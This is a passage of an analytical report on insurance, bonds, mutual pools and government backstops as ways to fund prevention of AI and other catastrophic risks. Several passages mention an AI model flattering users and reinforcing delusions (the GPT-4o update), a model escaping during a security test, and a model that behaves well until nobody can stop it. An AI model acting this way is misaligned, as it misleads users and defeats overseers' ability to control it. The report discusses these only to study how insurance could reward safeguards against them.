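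The forest resilience bond is actually a loan, and repayment never depended on whether the forest burned less. Blue Forest had considered tying repayment to results, but both the investors and the organisations repaying them preferred fixed sums, which also lowered the cost of borrowing. ImpactAlpha's *‘Forest resilience bonds’ show an ounce of prevention can slow wildfires* notes that nobody fully knows how much this kind of prevention reduces large fires. The repayment is good evidence that a water agency will pay for prevention, but it isn't good evidence that the prevention worked.

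### Payment by results

In 2016, Washington's water utility, DC Water, sold a $25 million bond tied to results to Goldman Sachs and the Calvert Foundation. The money was for porous pavements and planted areas that keep rainwater out of overloaded sewers. DC Water would pay the investors an extra $3.3 million if runoff fell by more than 41.3%, and the investors would pay DC Water $3.3 million if it fell by less than 18.6%. By 2021, the utility had measured a fall of nearly 20%, so neither payment was due.

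Here the investors would have shared the cost if the project had underperformed. That was possible because engineers could measure runoff on ordinary rainy days before and after construction. A contract that paid according to how many disasters a project had prevented would need decades of data.

A loan can also reward a good safety record. In 2021, the mining company Teck Resources arranged a $4 billion credit line whose price depends partly on how many serious safety incidents the company has. It is hard to tell whether such terms make a mine safer, because the company has much stronger reasons to avoid accidents. Loans of this type usually adjust the interest rate by a few hundredths of a percentage point. On a $500 million loan to a data centre, 0.05 percentage points would be worth $250,000 a year, which might pay for leak detectors but not for fire walls. A borrower could also meet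 its target by reporting fewer incidents.

Other lenders have tried to design loans that a homeowner repays out of lower insurance premiums. Kousky and You know of none that has succeeded at scale. The discounts often don't cover the cost of the work, and the homeowner could lose them at renewal.

### Research that insurers pay for

All of these contracts depend on someone already knowing which safeguards work. In North Carolina, that was IBHS, which published the FORTIFIED standard in 2010 and had tested the roofs in high winds at its laboratory long before NCIUA sold its bond. IBHS also runs the evaluations insurers use to check whether a roofer did the job properly. An August 2026 meeting agenda from NAIC (2026) marks the 100,000th FORTIFIED home.

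Because a single insurer can't recover the cost of such research, insurers have sometimes shared it. They founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894, as Trout and colleagues recount. Insurers paid to start the laboratory, but manufacturers later took over most of the cost by paying to have their products tested, because a safety label helped sell them.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety still relies on insurers for funding. In its own analysis of real crashes, drivers hit from the left side were 70% less likely to die in cars with its best side-impact rating than in cars with its worst. This shows that the rating reflects real differences in protection. It is less certain how much the institute improved safety, because manufacturers might have made some of the same changes anyway. But its ratings gave car buyers a reason to reward safer manufacturers, which a discount from one insurer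 could hardly have done.

### What a contract needs

Whoever pays for a safeguard has to get the money back, unless it is making a gift. Let C be the cost, D the yearly fall in expected losses, s the share of that fall which the payer keeps, and T the number of years it can count on keeping it. Ignoring interest and running costs, the contract makes sense for the payer if

s × D × T ≥ C

The parties therefore need a measured effect to agree on D, and someone has to keep a large enough share of the savings (s) for long enough (T). In North Carolina, D comes from claims and laboratory tests, s is high because NCIUA bears much of its own losses, and T is long because many homeowners can't leave.

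The fourth requirement is an independent check that the safeguard exists and still works. In the Alabama study, roofs with an IBHS inspection and certificate performed more than 50% better in a hurricane than roofs built to a similar code without them. According to the North Carolina Department of Insurance (2025), a third party verifies every roof that receives a grant. Without this check, some of the $10,000 grants would probably have paid for ordinary roofs.

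AI infrastructure offers very different candidates for this kind of contract:

| Requirement | Data centre fire system | Agent monitoring tool | Basic alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured effect | Fire tests and past claims | Clear for everyday mistakes, not for rare disasters | No measured effect on losses |
| Who keeps the savings | The owner and some of its insurers | Mostly the business using the agent | All developers, their insurers and the public |
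| Time to recover the cost | Several years | Months | Unknown |
| Independent check | An engineer can test the system | An auditor can examine the logs | Reviewers can judge the research, not the losses it prevents |

### A contract for a fire system

The fire system suits these contracts best. If the worst likely fire has a 0.2% annual chance, the fire walls and suppression system on the $20 billion example campus would cut expected losses by $9 million a year. Insurers of the middle and top layers would save $5 million of that, and the owner would save the other $4 million.

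Suppose the work costs $40 million. The owner and those insurers could agree to the following:

1. The insurers pay $16 million into an account before work starts. The owner borrows the other $24 million for ten years at 6% and repays about $3.3 million a year.
2. The owner can spend the account only on the fire protection. An engineer who works for neither side approves each payment and tests the system every year.
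3. The insurers keep the premium unchanged for four years. After that, the owner can ask for a lower one.
4. If the owner changes insurers during those four years, it refunds $4 million for each year left. It owes nothing if the insurers drop it or raise the price.

The insurers expect to save $20 million over the four years in return for their $16 million. The owner saves $4 million a year in expected losses and repays $3.3 million. The refund removes the insurers' usual fear that a competitor will get the benefit, and the lender doesn't have to guess what a future discount will be worth.

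The weak point is the 0.2% estimate, because a laboratory can measure how far a fire spreads but not how often one will start in a building of a new design. If the true chance is 0.1%, the insurers get back only $10 million of their $16 million, and the owner saves $2 million a year while repaying $3.3 million. The parties would probably spend most of the negotiation on this number. They might also have trouble getting several insurers to sign a four-year agreement.

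### Why the others fit badly

Suppose the retailer's invoice agent makes 100 mistakes a year, each costing $5,000, and a $100,000 subscription to a monitoring tool that blocks suspicious payments would halve the number of mistakes. The retailer could measure this effect by letting the tool block payments on half of the invoices and only record its warnings on the other half. Over a year, it would expect about 25 mistakes in the first group and 50 in the second, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

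But a retailer in this position doesn't need a financing contract. Mistakes of $5,000 may well fall below its deductible, in which case it keeps the whole $250,000 saving and recovers the price of the subscription within five months. Outside money would be more useful for preventing a rare disaster, such as the theft of the retailer's bank credentials, but no trial of reasonable length could show whether the tool had cut the annual chance of that from 0.1% to 0.05%.

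Basic alignment research, such as work on detecting whether a model is hiding its intentions, does worse on every requirement. For example, a $10 million programme that cut the annual chance of a $500 million accident from 1% to 0.9% at each of five developers would save society $2.5 million a year in expected harm, recovering its cost in four years. An insurer with a $50 million policy on one developer would save $50,000 a year. If the insurers of all five developers had identical policies and funded the research together, they would save $250,000 a year and need 40 years to recover the cost.

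Sharing the cost of research among insurers, which worked for cars and roofs, therefore wouldn't be enough at the limits that specialist AI insurers now offer. Each policy would have to cover $200 million for the insurers to break even in ten years. They would also have to trust that the research had produced the 0.1-point improvement, because a 1% annual chance of an accident at each of five developers means about one accident every twenty years, too few to show whether the research had helped.

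### Proposals for AI

Trout and colleagues want insurers and reinsurers to form or support a research body for AI agents, modeled on the Insurance Institute for Business & Home Safety and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. It would study failures that could affect many companies at once and develop shared methods for making agents safe. Trout and colleagues also suggest catastrophe bonds for the most extreme AI risks. Both ideas are recommendations to the industry, and Reti and Weil's plan for AI catastrophe bonds is also still a proposal.

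Money for AI safety research comes mostly from developers' own budgets, governments and donors. In 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI joined several philanthropists in starting an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million. The fund makes grants, so its funders get no money back if accidents become rarer.

A bond could add to such a fund without meeting the four requirements if the sponsor agreed to contribute. Reti and Weil expect $350 million to $500 million of cover at first, so a contribution at Cape Lookout Re's rate of 0.35% would be about $1.2 million to $1.8 million a year. Investors would have little reason to accept a lower coupon in exchange, because the research would be unlikely to reduce their risk before the bond ended. The developers would therefore bear nearly all of the cost.

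## Which harms a price on risk cannot reach

Basic alignment research attracts little insurance money partly because much of the harm it might prevent would never become a claim. Several other kinds of harm would also never become claims. In 1982, Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published nine criteria that the industry still uses to judge whether private insurers can cover a risk.

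### Berliner's nine criteria

The Geneva Association (2025) applied the criteria to generative AI and found difficulties with most of them.

| Criterion | What insurers need | Difficulty with generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses happen by chance | Without systematic testing, it is hard to tell whether failures are random |
| Maximum possible loss | They can survive the worst case | Bad AI-written code could disrupt services on a huge scale |
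| Average loss | A typical claim is moderate | False information and regulatory fines can be very costly |
| Loss frequency | Enough losses to estimate a rate | Little data so far |
| Information asymmetry | They know roughly what the customer knows | Customers' safeguards are hard to check |
| Adequate premiums | The price covers costs and customers can afford it | Uncertainty raises the price, especially for small firms |
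| Acceptable limits | Cover is large enough to be useful | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | Cover fits society's values | Some AI content is harmful or biased |
| Legality | The law permits and defines the cover | Copyright and liability law are still changing |

*Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), the association's own summary, identifies maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry as the three main failures. CSIS reports this assessment inconsistently. It lists the same three failures in one passage but replaces average loss with loss frequency in another. It also counts five criteria under milder strain in one place and six in another. The association's list is more reliable because its full report predicts that AI losses will become frequent enough in the medium term.

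Audits and monitoring can reduce information asymmetry, but they do less about the size of losses. CSIS illustrates the problem with average loss by comparing the 812 Canadian dollars that a chatbot's mistake cost Air Canada with the $25 million that the engineering firm Arup lost to a deepfake fraud. An insurer would probably price such different events separately, which would make each average more meaningful.

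The Geneva Association rates generative AI as a single risk and calls its ratings subjective. Leung and colleagues get a more useful result by applying a condensed list of six criteria to separate threats. Invented facts and model drift meet all six. The failure of a widely used model doesn't meet three of them, because the losses aren't independent, the total has no clear ceiling, and no customer would pay a premium high enough to cover the worst case.

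### Losses that arrive together

An insurer can promise to pay large claims out of small premiums because its customers rarely all claim at once. Suppose it sells n policies, each with a loss whose variance (a measure of spread) is σ². Let r be the correlation between any two losses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always rise and fall together. The variance of the average loss per policy is

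σ²/n + (1 − 1/n)rσ²

As the insurer sells more policies, the first term shrinks towards zero, but the second approaches rσ² and stays there.

If each policyholder has a 1% chance of a $1 million loss each year, the expected annual loss is $10,000 per policy. The table gives the standard deviation of the average loss, which is the square root of its variance.

| Policies | Independent losses | Correlation of 0.05 |
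|---|---|---|
| 1 | $99,500 | $99,500 |
| 100 | $9,950 | $24,300 |
| 10,000 | $995 | $22,300 |
| 1,000,000 | $100 | $22,200 |

Even a small correlation of 0.05 can come from a very rare event that hits every policyholder at once. Suppose 10,000 policyholders use the same AI model, and each year there is a 0.05% chance, or about once in 2,000 years, of a fault that causes a loss at all of them. The rest of each policyholder's 1% risk comes from its own mistakes. The shared fault accounts for a twentieth of expected losses but creates a correlation of about 0.05. The insurer pays about $95 million in claims in an ordinary year and owes $10 billion in the year of the fault. At a loading of 0.4, that is about 70 years of premiums.

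The real market is only slightly less concentrated than this. Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models for more than 80% of deployments. If those three had equal shares, a fault at one would hit about 2,700 of the 10,000 policyholders and cost $2.7 billion. Because any of the three could have a fault, the insurer should expect a loss of this size about once in 670 years. Regulators typically require insurers to hold enough capital for a loss expected once in 200 years, so an insurer could meet the rules and still fail.

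An insurer in this position is itself judgment-proof. The faults would cost its policyholders an average of $4 million a year, but an insurer with $700 million of capital can lose only that $700 million, which averages about $1 million a year. It therefore has about a quarter of the incentive to prevent the faults that it would have if it could pay every claim.

Shared faults have already happened on a small scale. In 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable and withdrew the update a week later, after many people found that the model flattered users and reinforced their delusions. Researchers also found a weakness that could have exposed customer data from every agent built on Salesforce's Agentforce platform. Trout and colleagues note that researchers found most of the known weaknesses before anyone exploited them at scale.

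Trout and colleagues also give two reasons why one provider's failure might do less damage than its market share would lead one to expect. Each provider runs several families of models with different weaknesses, and most companies that build AI applications keep a backup from another provider. Leung and colleagues expect backups to reduce the correlation too, if they work. But a backup is most useful in an outage, when everyone knows that the main model has failed. It helps little when the main model keeps running but gives slightly wrong answers, because nobody has a reason to switch.

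Businesses that use different models can also suffer losses at the same time. If an appeal court widened the liability of companies that use AI agents, claims could rise for all of them, whichever provider they used. Unexpected changes in liability law helped bring the American liability insurance market close to collapse in the 1980s.

For now, insurers handle the danger by keeping limits low and excluding failures at model providers. CSIS reports that Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers can't afford a provider's mistake that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". The exclusion protects insurers' capital, but it also removes their interest in whether customers have a backup for the shared model.

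### Losses with no natural ceiling

A single accident can also be too large to insure. Suppose the chance that an AI accident costs more than x in a given year is

1% × ($1 billion / x)

for any x above $1 billion. The chance of a loss above $10 billion is then 0.1%, and the chance of one above $100 billion is 0.01%. Statisticians call this a heavy tail, because the chance of a loss falls slowly as the loss gets larger.

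The expected cost of a layer of insurance is the chance that the loss reaches each dollar in the layer, added up over the whole layer. For a layer that runs from any amount a to ten times a, that is

$10 million × ln(10a/a) = $10 million × ln 10 ≈ $23 million

The answer doesn't depend on a, so every tenfold layer has the same expected cost, but the capital needed to back it differs from layer to layer. The last column assumes that investors put up the full amount, as they do for a catastrophe bond, and want an extra 2% a year for it.

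| Layer | Chance of reaching it | Expected cost per year | Capital at risk | Investors' extra return per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 1% | $23 million | $9 billion | $180 million |
| $10 billion to $100 billion | 0.1% | $23 million | $90 billion | $1.8 billion |
| $100 billion to $1 trillion | 0.01% | $23 million | $900 billion | $18 billion |

Cover for the top layer would cost nearly 800 times its expected loss, so nobody would buy it. An insurer that caps its cover at $10 billion leaves $23 million a year of expected loss unpriced in each of the next two layers.

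The limit weakens the reward for prevention, as the layers of a data centre's cover do. A safeguard that halved the chance of every accident above $1 billion would save about $35 million a year across the three layers, but the insurer of the first layer would save less than $12 million.

Pooling doesn't help with a tail this heavy, even if the accidents are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 100 developers with this risk. One $100 billion accident would bring the average loss to $1 billion per developer. Each developer has a 0.01% chance of causing an accident at least that large, so the chance across all 100 is about 1%. This is the same as the chance that a single developer causes a loss above $1 billion. A policy limit makes pooling work again, but only by leaving the largest losses with the developers or their victims.

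Insurers may also fail to pool a risk that the industry as a whole has enough capital to share. The economists Rustam Ibragimov, Dwight Jaffee and Johan Walden described how this can happen in a 2009 paper, *Nondiversification Traps in Catastrophe Insurance Markets*. If losses have heavy tails and insurers can lose no more than their capital, pooling may benefit them only once many take part. Each may then decline to join unless someone brings them in together.

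How much this matters for AI depends on how quickly the chance of a loss falls as its size grows, which nobody knows. If there were a 1% annual chance of a loss above $1 billion, and the chance of exceeding a given size fell with the square of that size, covering the layer from $1 billion to $10 billion would cost $9 million a year. Covering the layer from $10 billion to $100 billion would cost only $900,000, so a $10 billion limit would leave little of the expected loss unpriced. Insurers won't learn the answer from claims soon, because at that rate a loss above $1 billion would happen about once a century.

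Martin Weitzman reached a related conclusion about climate change in a 2009 paper. When people have to estimate a heavy tail from limited evidence, the expected cost of disaster can depend mainly on the largest loss they include. In the AI example, the expected cost rises from $46 million to $69 million a year if the worst possible accident costs $1 trillion instead of $100 billion. William Nordhaus objected that Weitzman's strongest result holds only under special assumptions about the tail and about how much people would give up to avoid ruin.

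Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes below about $50 billion and almost none above that. For comparison, they cite estimates that the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, when a faulty software update disabled computers around the world, cost the United States tens of billions of dollars, and that Covid-19 cost it about $20 trillion.

### Claims that arrive decades later

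In the case of asbestos, insurers set prices long before they learned about the danger. Factories and shipyards used asbestos as insulation for decades before workers began to sue in large numbers. Mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, usually appears 20 to 50 years after exposure. By 2002, about 730,000 people had filed claims in the United States, and companies and their insurers had spent about $70 billion on them, according to a 2005 RAND Corporation report.

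Many of those claims fell on old occurrence policies, which covered any injury during the policy period, however much later the victim sued. Insurers had set the premiums with ordinary accidents in mind, so a shipyard owner in the 1950s got no discount for using a safer material. Insurers could raise premiums once they understood the risk, but an increase in 1985 couldn't protect someone who had breathed in the fibres in 1955.

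Even an insurer that had foreseen the disease would have given it less weight than an immediate injury. At 5% interest, an insurer can meet a $1 million claim due in 30 years by setting aside about $230,000 today. A safeguard that prevented that claim would therefore earn less than a quarter of the premium discount given for preventing the same injury this year.

Insurers can avoid very late claims by selling claims-made policies, which cover only claims that arrive while the policy is in force. The insurer then has to predict next year's lawsuits instead of those of the next 50 years. Testudo's AI policy works this way, as does a pilot policy from PICC, a state-controlled Chinese insurer, which covers AI content that infringes someone's copyright or damages their reputation. The Geneva Association notes that the victim has to file a formal claim during the policy period.

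The risk remains after the insurer stops covering it. Suppose a hospital's AI tool misses a slow-growing tumour in 2027 and the patient finds out in 2033. An occurrence policy from 2027 would cover the claim, but a claims-made policy from that year would not, because the claim came too late, and by 2033 the hospital's insurer may have excluded AI. The patient could then collect only what the hospital could afford. An insurer that expects to leave the market by 2030 has no financial reason to ask how well the tool detects slow-growing tumours.

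Trout and colleagues think AI will lead to fewer late claims than toxic substances, because developers rebuild so much of the technology every few months. This is a good argument about security weaknesses, since a flaw can't cause new losses once the software containing it is gone. It is less convincing for decisions a model has already made. Replacing the hospital's tool in 2028 wouldn't correct the scan from 2027, and a building designed with a faulty AI calculation could stand for decades before the fault mattered.

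### Harms without a claimant

Some harm never leads to a claim because it is spread too thinly. If a shopping agent's bias cost 50 million people $2 each, the total would be $100 million, but nobody would hire a lawyer over $2. The victims might be able to sue as a group, but if the chance of a successful group claim were 5%, the expected liability would be $5 million. An insurer would then value preventing the harm at $5 million, a twentieth of what the victims lost.

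A company can also escape liability for a larger harm if nobody can prove who suffered it. Suppose a million people follow a chatbot's health advice, and 11,000 of them develop a serious illness that would have affected 10,000 anyway. The advice made 1,000 people ill, but any one patient has only a one in 11 chance of being among them. A court that requires each patient to show that the advice more likely than not caused their illness would reject all 11,000 claims. The insurer would pay nothing, so it would have no reason to offer a discount for better advice.

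Damage to public information is even harder to claim for. If fake videos make voters doubt genuine ones, no single voter can show how that doubt harmed them or which video caused it. The Geneva Association leaves election deepfakes and declining public trust out of its assessment and recommends a separate study. Trout and colleagues note that public databases of AI incidents often include such diffuse harms, which insurers can't cover because nobody can sue over them.

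Even a disaster with obvious victims may do most of its damage indirectly. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost the United States about $150 billion in today's money, including $14 billion for deaths and $42 billion for damaged property. Researchers attribute much of the rest to fear, which changed how people travelled and spent. A restaurant that loses customers because people are afraid to go out usually has no damaged property to claim for. An AI disaster could likewise cost businesses far more through lost confidence than insurers pay to its direct victims.

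### Extinction

Insurance can't put a meaningful price on human extinction, because nobody would be left to pay the claim or receive it. An insurer could sell a trillion dollars of extinction cover for $1 and never lose money on it, whether the annual chance of extinction was one in a million or one in ten. The premium therefore wouldn't reflect the danger or give the developer a reason to reduce it.

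Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, treats existential catastrophe as an extreme case of the judgment-proof problem. A government can pay for damage from other disasters when the company responsible can't afford to, but it couldn't pay after an existential catastrophe.

An insurance contract could be worthless to the survivors of a catastrophe if courts and banks had stopped working. Cover for the most destructive events is therefore less useful to buyers, even when an insurer is willing to offer it.

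### Where discounts send prevention money

These gaps could affect how a developer divides its safety budget. Suppose it can afford only one $4 million project this year. The table gives the average benefit of each project it could choose.

| Project | Fall in insured claims | Fall in harm nobody can claim for | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for copyrighted text | $6 million | None | $6 million |
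| Tests for models that hide their intentions | $1 million | $20 million | $21 million |

The tests do more than three times as much good. A premium based on expected claims would reward the filter six times as well.

An uninsured developer would have much the same incentive, because it too would have to pay copyright claims and could ignore harm that nobody can sue over. The bias therefore comes mainly from liability law. Insurance could strengthen this bias if preparing for an insurer's audit took up the time of staff who would otherwise work on the tests, or if passing the audit convinced managers that they had dealt with the danger. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when an employee has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them, strong rewards for the measured tasks can draw effort away from the others.

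The Geneva Association similarly warns that, with AI, businesses that rely too heavily on insurance may neglect safeguards such as bias checks. This is a plausible concern rather than a finding. The effect on the leading developers is probably small now, because they hold so little cover compared with what they might owe. It would matter more if they bought larger policies whose conditions dealt mainly with copyright, privacy and everyday mistakes.

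### Safeguards that reduce both kinds of harm

Many safeguards don't force this choice. The separate test network makes an escape less likely, whether the escaped model would do $50 million of insured damage or something far worse. A premium discount based only on the insured damage can pay for the network, and everyone else then gets protection against larger disasters for free.

But the discount still reflects only damage below the policy limit, so it won't pay for further precautions that are justified only by damage above the limit.

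Nobody can insure extinction itself, but Trout and colleagues hope to extend the effect by insuring risks that are correlated with it. A natural candidate is the escape of a model during a security test. Such an escape may do only modest damage, but the poor isolation that allows it could also contribute to a catastrophe. An insurer that pays for small escapes will want better isolation. Weil would strengthen the incentive by having courts award extra damages for such harms.

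The main difficulty is finding a proxy that rises and falls with the larger danger. Trout warned in 2024 that there might be few such proxies. A model that behaved well until nobody could stop it would cause no smaller losses beforehand, so its developer would have a clean claims record. A developer could also cut the cost of small escapes by shutting models down faster, without making them less likely to try to escape. Faster shutdowns would protect the public from slow accidents but might not help with fast ones.

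Insurers don't need a proxy if they can model the disaster directly. A scenario model starts with a defined event, such as a fault in one provider's AI model that goes unnoticed for a week. The modeller works out which businesses use that AI model, how the fault would spread to their customers, and which policies would pay out. Trout and colleagues want each scenario to include the largest probable loss, the capital insurers would use up, and the loss to expect once in 100 or 250 years. Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies have already done this for cyberattacks.

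Insurers would first need to know which policyholders depend on which providers, but Trout and colleagues report that nobody tracks this systematically. With that information, an insurer could estimate the correlation between its policies. It could then charge more to businesses without a backup, or cover provider failures up to a limit it could afford. It might also help fund protections that no single customer would buy, such as a system that automatically isolates groups of agents when they start to behave abnormally, much as a stock exchange halts trading.

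Nuclear power gives some reason for optimism that risk can be modelled without a long record of accidents. According to Trout and colleagues, insurers were rating nuclear incidents with remarkable accuracy by the 1970s, despite very little data. They credit much of this to on-site inspections and the insurers' own engineers. But those engineers studied a limited number of plants that stayed in one place, whereas a model provider can change its product every few months and customers can put it to new uses without telling anyone.

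Scenarios also estimate the size of a loss better than its probability. Counting a model provider's customers may show that a fault would cost $2.7 billion, but not whether to expect it once in 70 years or once in 700. The expected cost is about $39 million a year at the higher rate and $4 million at the lower. Even if insurers can't agree on a price, they can use the scenario to limit their coverage to a loss they could survive. For the health advice and the fake videos, a model could estimate the total harm without identifying anyone an insurer would have to pay.

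## Compulsory cover, mutual insurers and public backstops

A scenario model can estimate how large a disaster might be, but someone still has to agree to pay for it. When private insurers wouldn't cover nuclear accidents, the American government made nuclear operators buy cover and share one another's losses. It also promised to pay most of the cost of a very large terrorist attack after insurers refused to cover terrorism in the wake of 2001. Both arrangements compensate victims, but only the nuclear one does much to prevent accidents.

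### Nuclear power

In the 1950s, few American electricity companies would build a nuclear plant without affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made cover compulsory and capped what the industry could owe. The first $500 million of cover now comes from American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of insurance companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

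| Part of the loss | Who pays |
|---|---|
| First $500 million | ANI, under the policy for that site |
| Next $15.8 billion | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to $165.9 million per reactor |
| Above $16.3 billion | Nobody in advance; Congress decides |

ANI has a reason to prevent accidents because it pays first. Its nuclear engineers inspect every plant it insures, and it adds a surcharge where they find problems. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Trout describes a 1981 study that worked backwards from premiums and found that insurers expected serious core damage about once in 400 years of running a reactor. A government report had estimated once in 20,000 years. In 1992, researchers compared both estimates with actual accidents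 and found that the insurers' was closer.

In the owners' layer, by contrast, owners pay the same share for every reactor, whoever caused the accident. After a $10 billion accident, they would owe about $100 million per reactor. A careless owner therefore saves little on this layer by improving safety, but the owners of the other 94 reactors have a reason to monitor that owner.

They do so through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry set up in 1979. Electricity companies pay for it and their chief executives sit on its board, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026). INPO inspects plants and recommends changes. It normally keeps its findings private, but when one company ignored its warnings, INPO took them to the company's board and the regulator, and two top executives lost their jobs. *Liability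 and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) cites this case as evidence of INPO's power.

INPO's other source of power is insurance. Operators must carry at least $1.06 billion of cover per site to stabilise and clean up a damaged plant. The only insurer that sells it is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual that the operators own, and NEIL requires its members to join INPO. NEIL also has its own loss-prevention engineers. After a bad year, it can demand up to ten times a member's annual premium, according to the rating agency AM Best. INPO's findings can affect premiums as well. ANI's surcharges correlate with INPO's safety index, though both may reflect the same conditions at the plant.

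### Three Mile Island

Nuclear operators had been buying compulsory insurance for more than twenty years when a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979. The insurance worked well as compensation. Insurers had $140 million available, and their staff advanced living expenses to families who had left the area and repaid lost wages to more than 600 individuals and families. Insurers paid about $71 million in total, including legal costs.

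Insurance had failed as prevention. The nuclear industry founded INPO in response, and the regulator began to require clean-up cover. Nuclear power's later record is therefore better evidence for insurance combined with peer inspection and a strong regulator than for insurance alone, and nobody can say how much each contributed.

The system also has less influence over newcomers. E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* reports that several reactor start-ups had not committed to joining INPO's programmes. Owners of reactors below 100 megawatts also don't contribute to the owners' layer, so they don't share the cost of an accident elsewhere. A scheme for AI would face the same problem if it left out small developers with dangerous models.

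### Terrorism insurance after 2001

Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers usually covered terrorism under ordinary business policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and insurers then excluded terrorism or charged far more to cover it. At Chicago's O'Hare Airport, the price of each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. Construction projects stopped because their loans required insurance that nobody would sell.

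In the United States, the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 requires insurers to offer terrorism cover to businesses. After a large attack, each insurer pays a deductible based on its premiums, and the government pays most of the rest. The Treasury may later recover its money through a surcharge on commercial premiums (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026).

Terrorism cover became available again, but the scheme does little to reward precautions. A business that strengthens its building pays the same surcharge as one that doesn't. Trout found evidence that insurers price terrorism risk by industry, which is much coarser than pricing individual safeguards. Trout and colleagues call the scheme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has made businesses less careful.

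The most useful feature of the US terrorism insurance programme for prevention may be an annual exercise in which the Treasury describes an imaginary attack and asks insurers what it would cost them. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane full of fuel into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. Carpenter and colleagues want a similar exercise for AI disasters. They put the running costs of the whole terrorism programme at $4 million to $7 million a year. An AI exercise wouldn't pay for any safeguards, but a government could use it to decide which ones to require.

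### A mutual insurer for AI developers

Trout wants a law that makes a few leading developers insure against specific catastrophes, such as attacks on critical infrastructure or harm from biological weapons. Each developer would need a policy of about $2 billion or more, from an insurer with a high financial rating. The policy couldn't exclude the named catastrophes, and a developer couldn't buy it from its own captive insurer.

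Insurers told Trout that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of this cover at 6% to 10% of the policy limit per year. Trout expects few to offer cover beyond $500 million. The law is meant to push developers into forming a mutual insurer like NEIL. If they refused, the government could force insurers into a pool, as it did for nuclear power, but this would probably cost developers more. At 6% to 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. A mutual would return any surplus to its members.

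A mutual with policies this large could afford research that today's AI insurers can't. With $50 million policies, the insurers of five developers would need 40 years to recover the cost of the example $10 million alignment programme. If the research worked, a mutual that covered all five for $2 billion each would save the full $2.5 million a year and recover the cost in four years.

Trout contrasts this with a broad law requiring many AI companies to buy about $100 million of cover each. Insurers would compete on price and exclude catastrophes where they could. Victims of ordinary accidents might be better off, but the law would do little to prevent disasters.

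According to Trout, nearly all the best-known cases of insurers improving safety involve mutuals. Members know their industry, can put pressure on one another, and share the benefits of research. But the American electricity companies that founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations mostly had local monopolies, so an operator lost little by showing another how it ran its plant. AI developers compete for the same customers, and an inspector on loan from a competitor could learn valuable secrets. A mutual for AI developers would need its own inspectors, and its members would have to trust them.

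### Fees set from expert surveys

In 2024, Trout proposed a government scheme for disasters that no private insurer could cover. Before training a model above a certain size, a developer would pay a fee based on the expected harm. If experts put the chance of a $1 trillion disaster at 0.01%, the fee would be $100 million. Because the government would collect the fee in advance, the scheme could in principle price even the risk of extinction.

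The estimates would come from a regular survey of independent experts and developers. The survey would use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards respondents whose answer proves more common than the group predicted. For example, if respondents expected 10% of the group to answer "one in 10,000" and 25% did, everyone who gave that answer would earn a bonus. Respondents can expect to earn the most by answering honestly, as long as most other people do too. To stop developers from lying to cut their own fees, the government could leave out a developer's answers when it calculates that developer's fee.

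Part of the revenue would go to safety research. Developers would choose projects to support, and the government would raise each project's funding to

(√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

where each c is one developer's contribution. If five developers each gave $1 million, the project would get $25 million. If one developer gave $5 million, the project would get only that $5 million. The formula favours research that many developers want, which is the kind that a single developer has least reason to fund.

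This scheme pays for prevention more directly than any other proposal here, but it depends on the survey. The rewards encourage experts to answer honestly, but honest experts can still share the same mistake. Trout also suggests basing fees on the computing power used in training, and the sample survey question asks about a model of a given size without mentioning its safeguards. Two developers training equally large models could then pay the same fee even if one was far more careful. Trout criticises the government's old nuclear fees for the same fault, because they depended only on a plant's maximum power. To reward a careful developer, the survey would have to ask about each developer separately.

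### Sharing losses between developers and the government

*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes three tiers of cover. Leading developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry pool would absorb recurring, non-catastrophic losses, and the federal government would reinsure extreme ones. Safety practices would become conditions of cover. One risk is that the pool would take over the frequent losses from which private insurers can learn most about each developer. The pool would need to base each member's charges on its record so that careful developers still pay less.

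Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that if one developer causes more harm than it can pay for, the others cover the rest in proportion to how risky they are. This would give them a reason to monitor one another and share safety tools. Friedman models the proposal on the state funds that pay policyholders when an insurer fails.

Under the simplest version, the developer at fault would have to use up its own money before the others paid. Friedman worries that this could bankrupt a company close to an important safety discovery, and considers having the others pay sooner, with their payments treated as loans. The plan also needs a good measure of risk. Friedman suggests a formula that includes computing power, model size and AI revenue, which all measure a developer's size rather than its caution.

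In September 2026, CSIS recommended a federal backstop modelled on the layered insurance system for nuclear accidents. It cites a sketch by Trout and colleagues with about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars. The government would cover losses beyond both, but Congress would wait for better data on AI incidents before setting the amounts.

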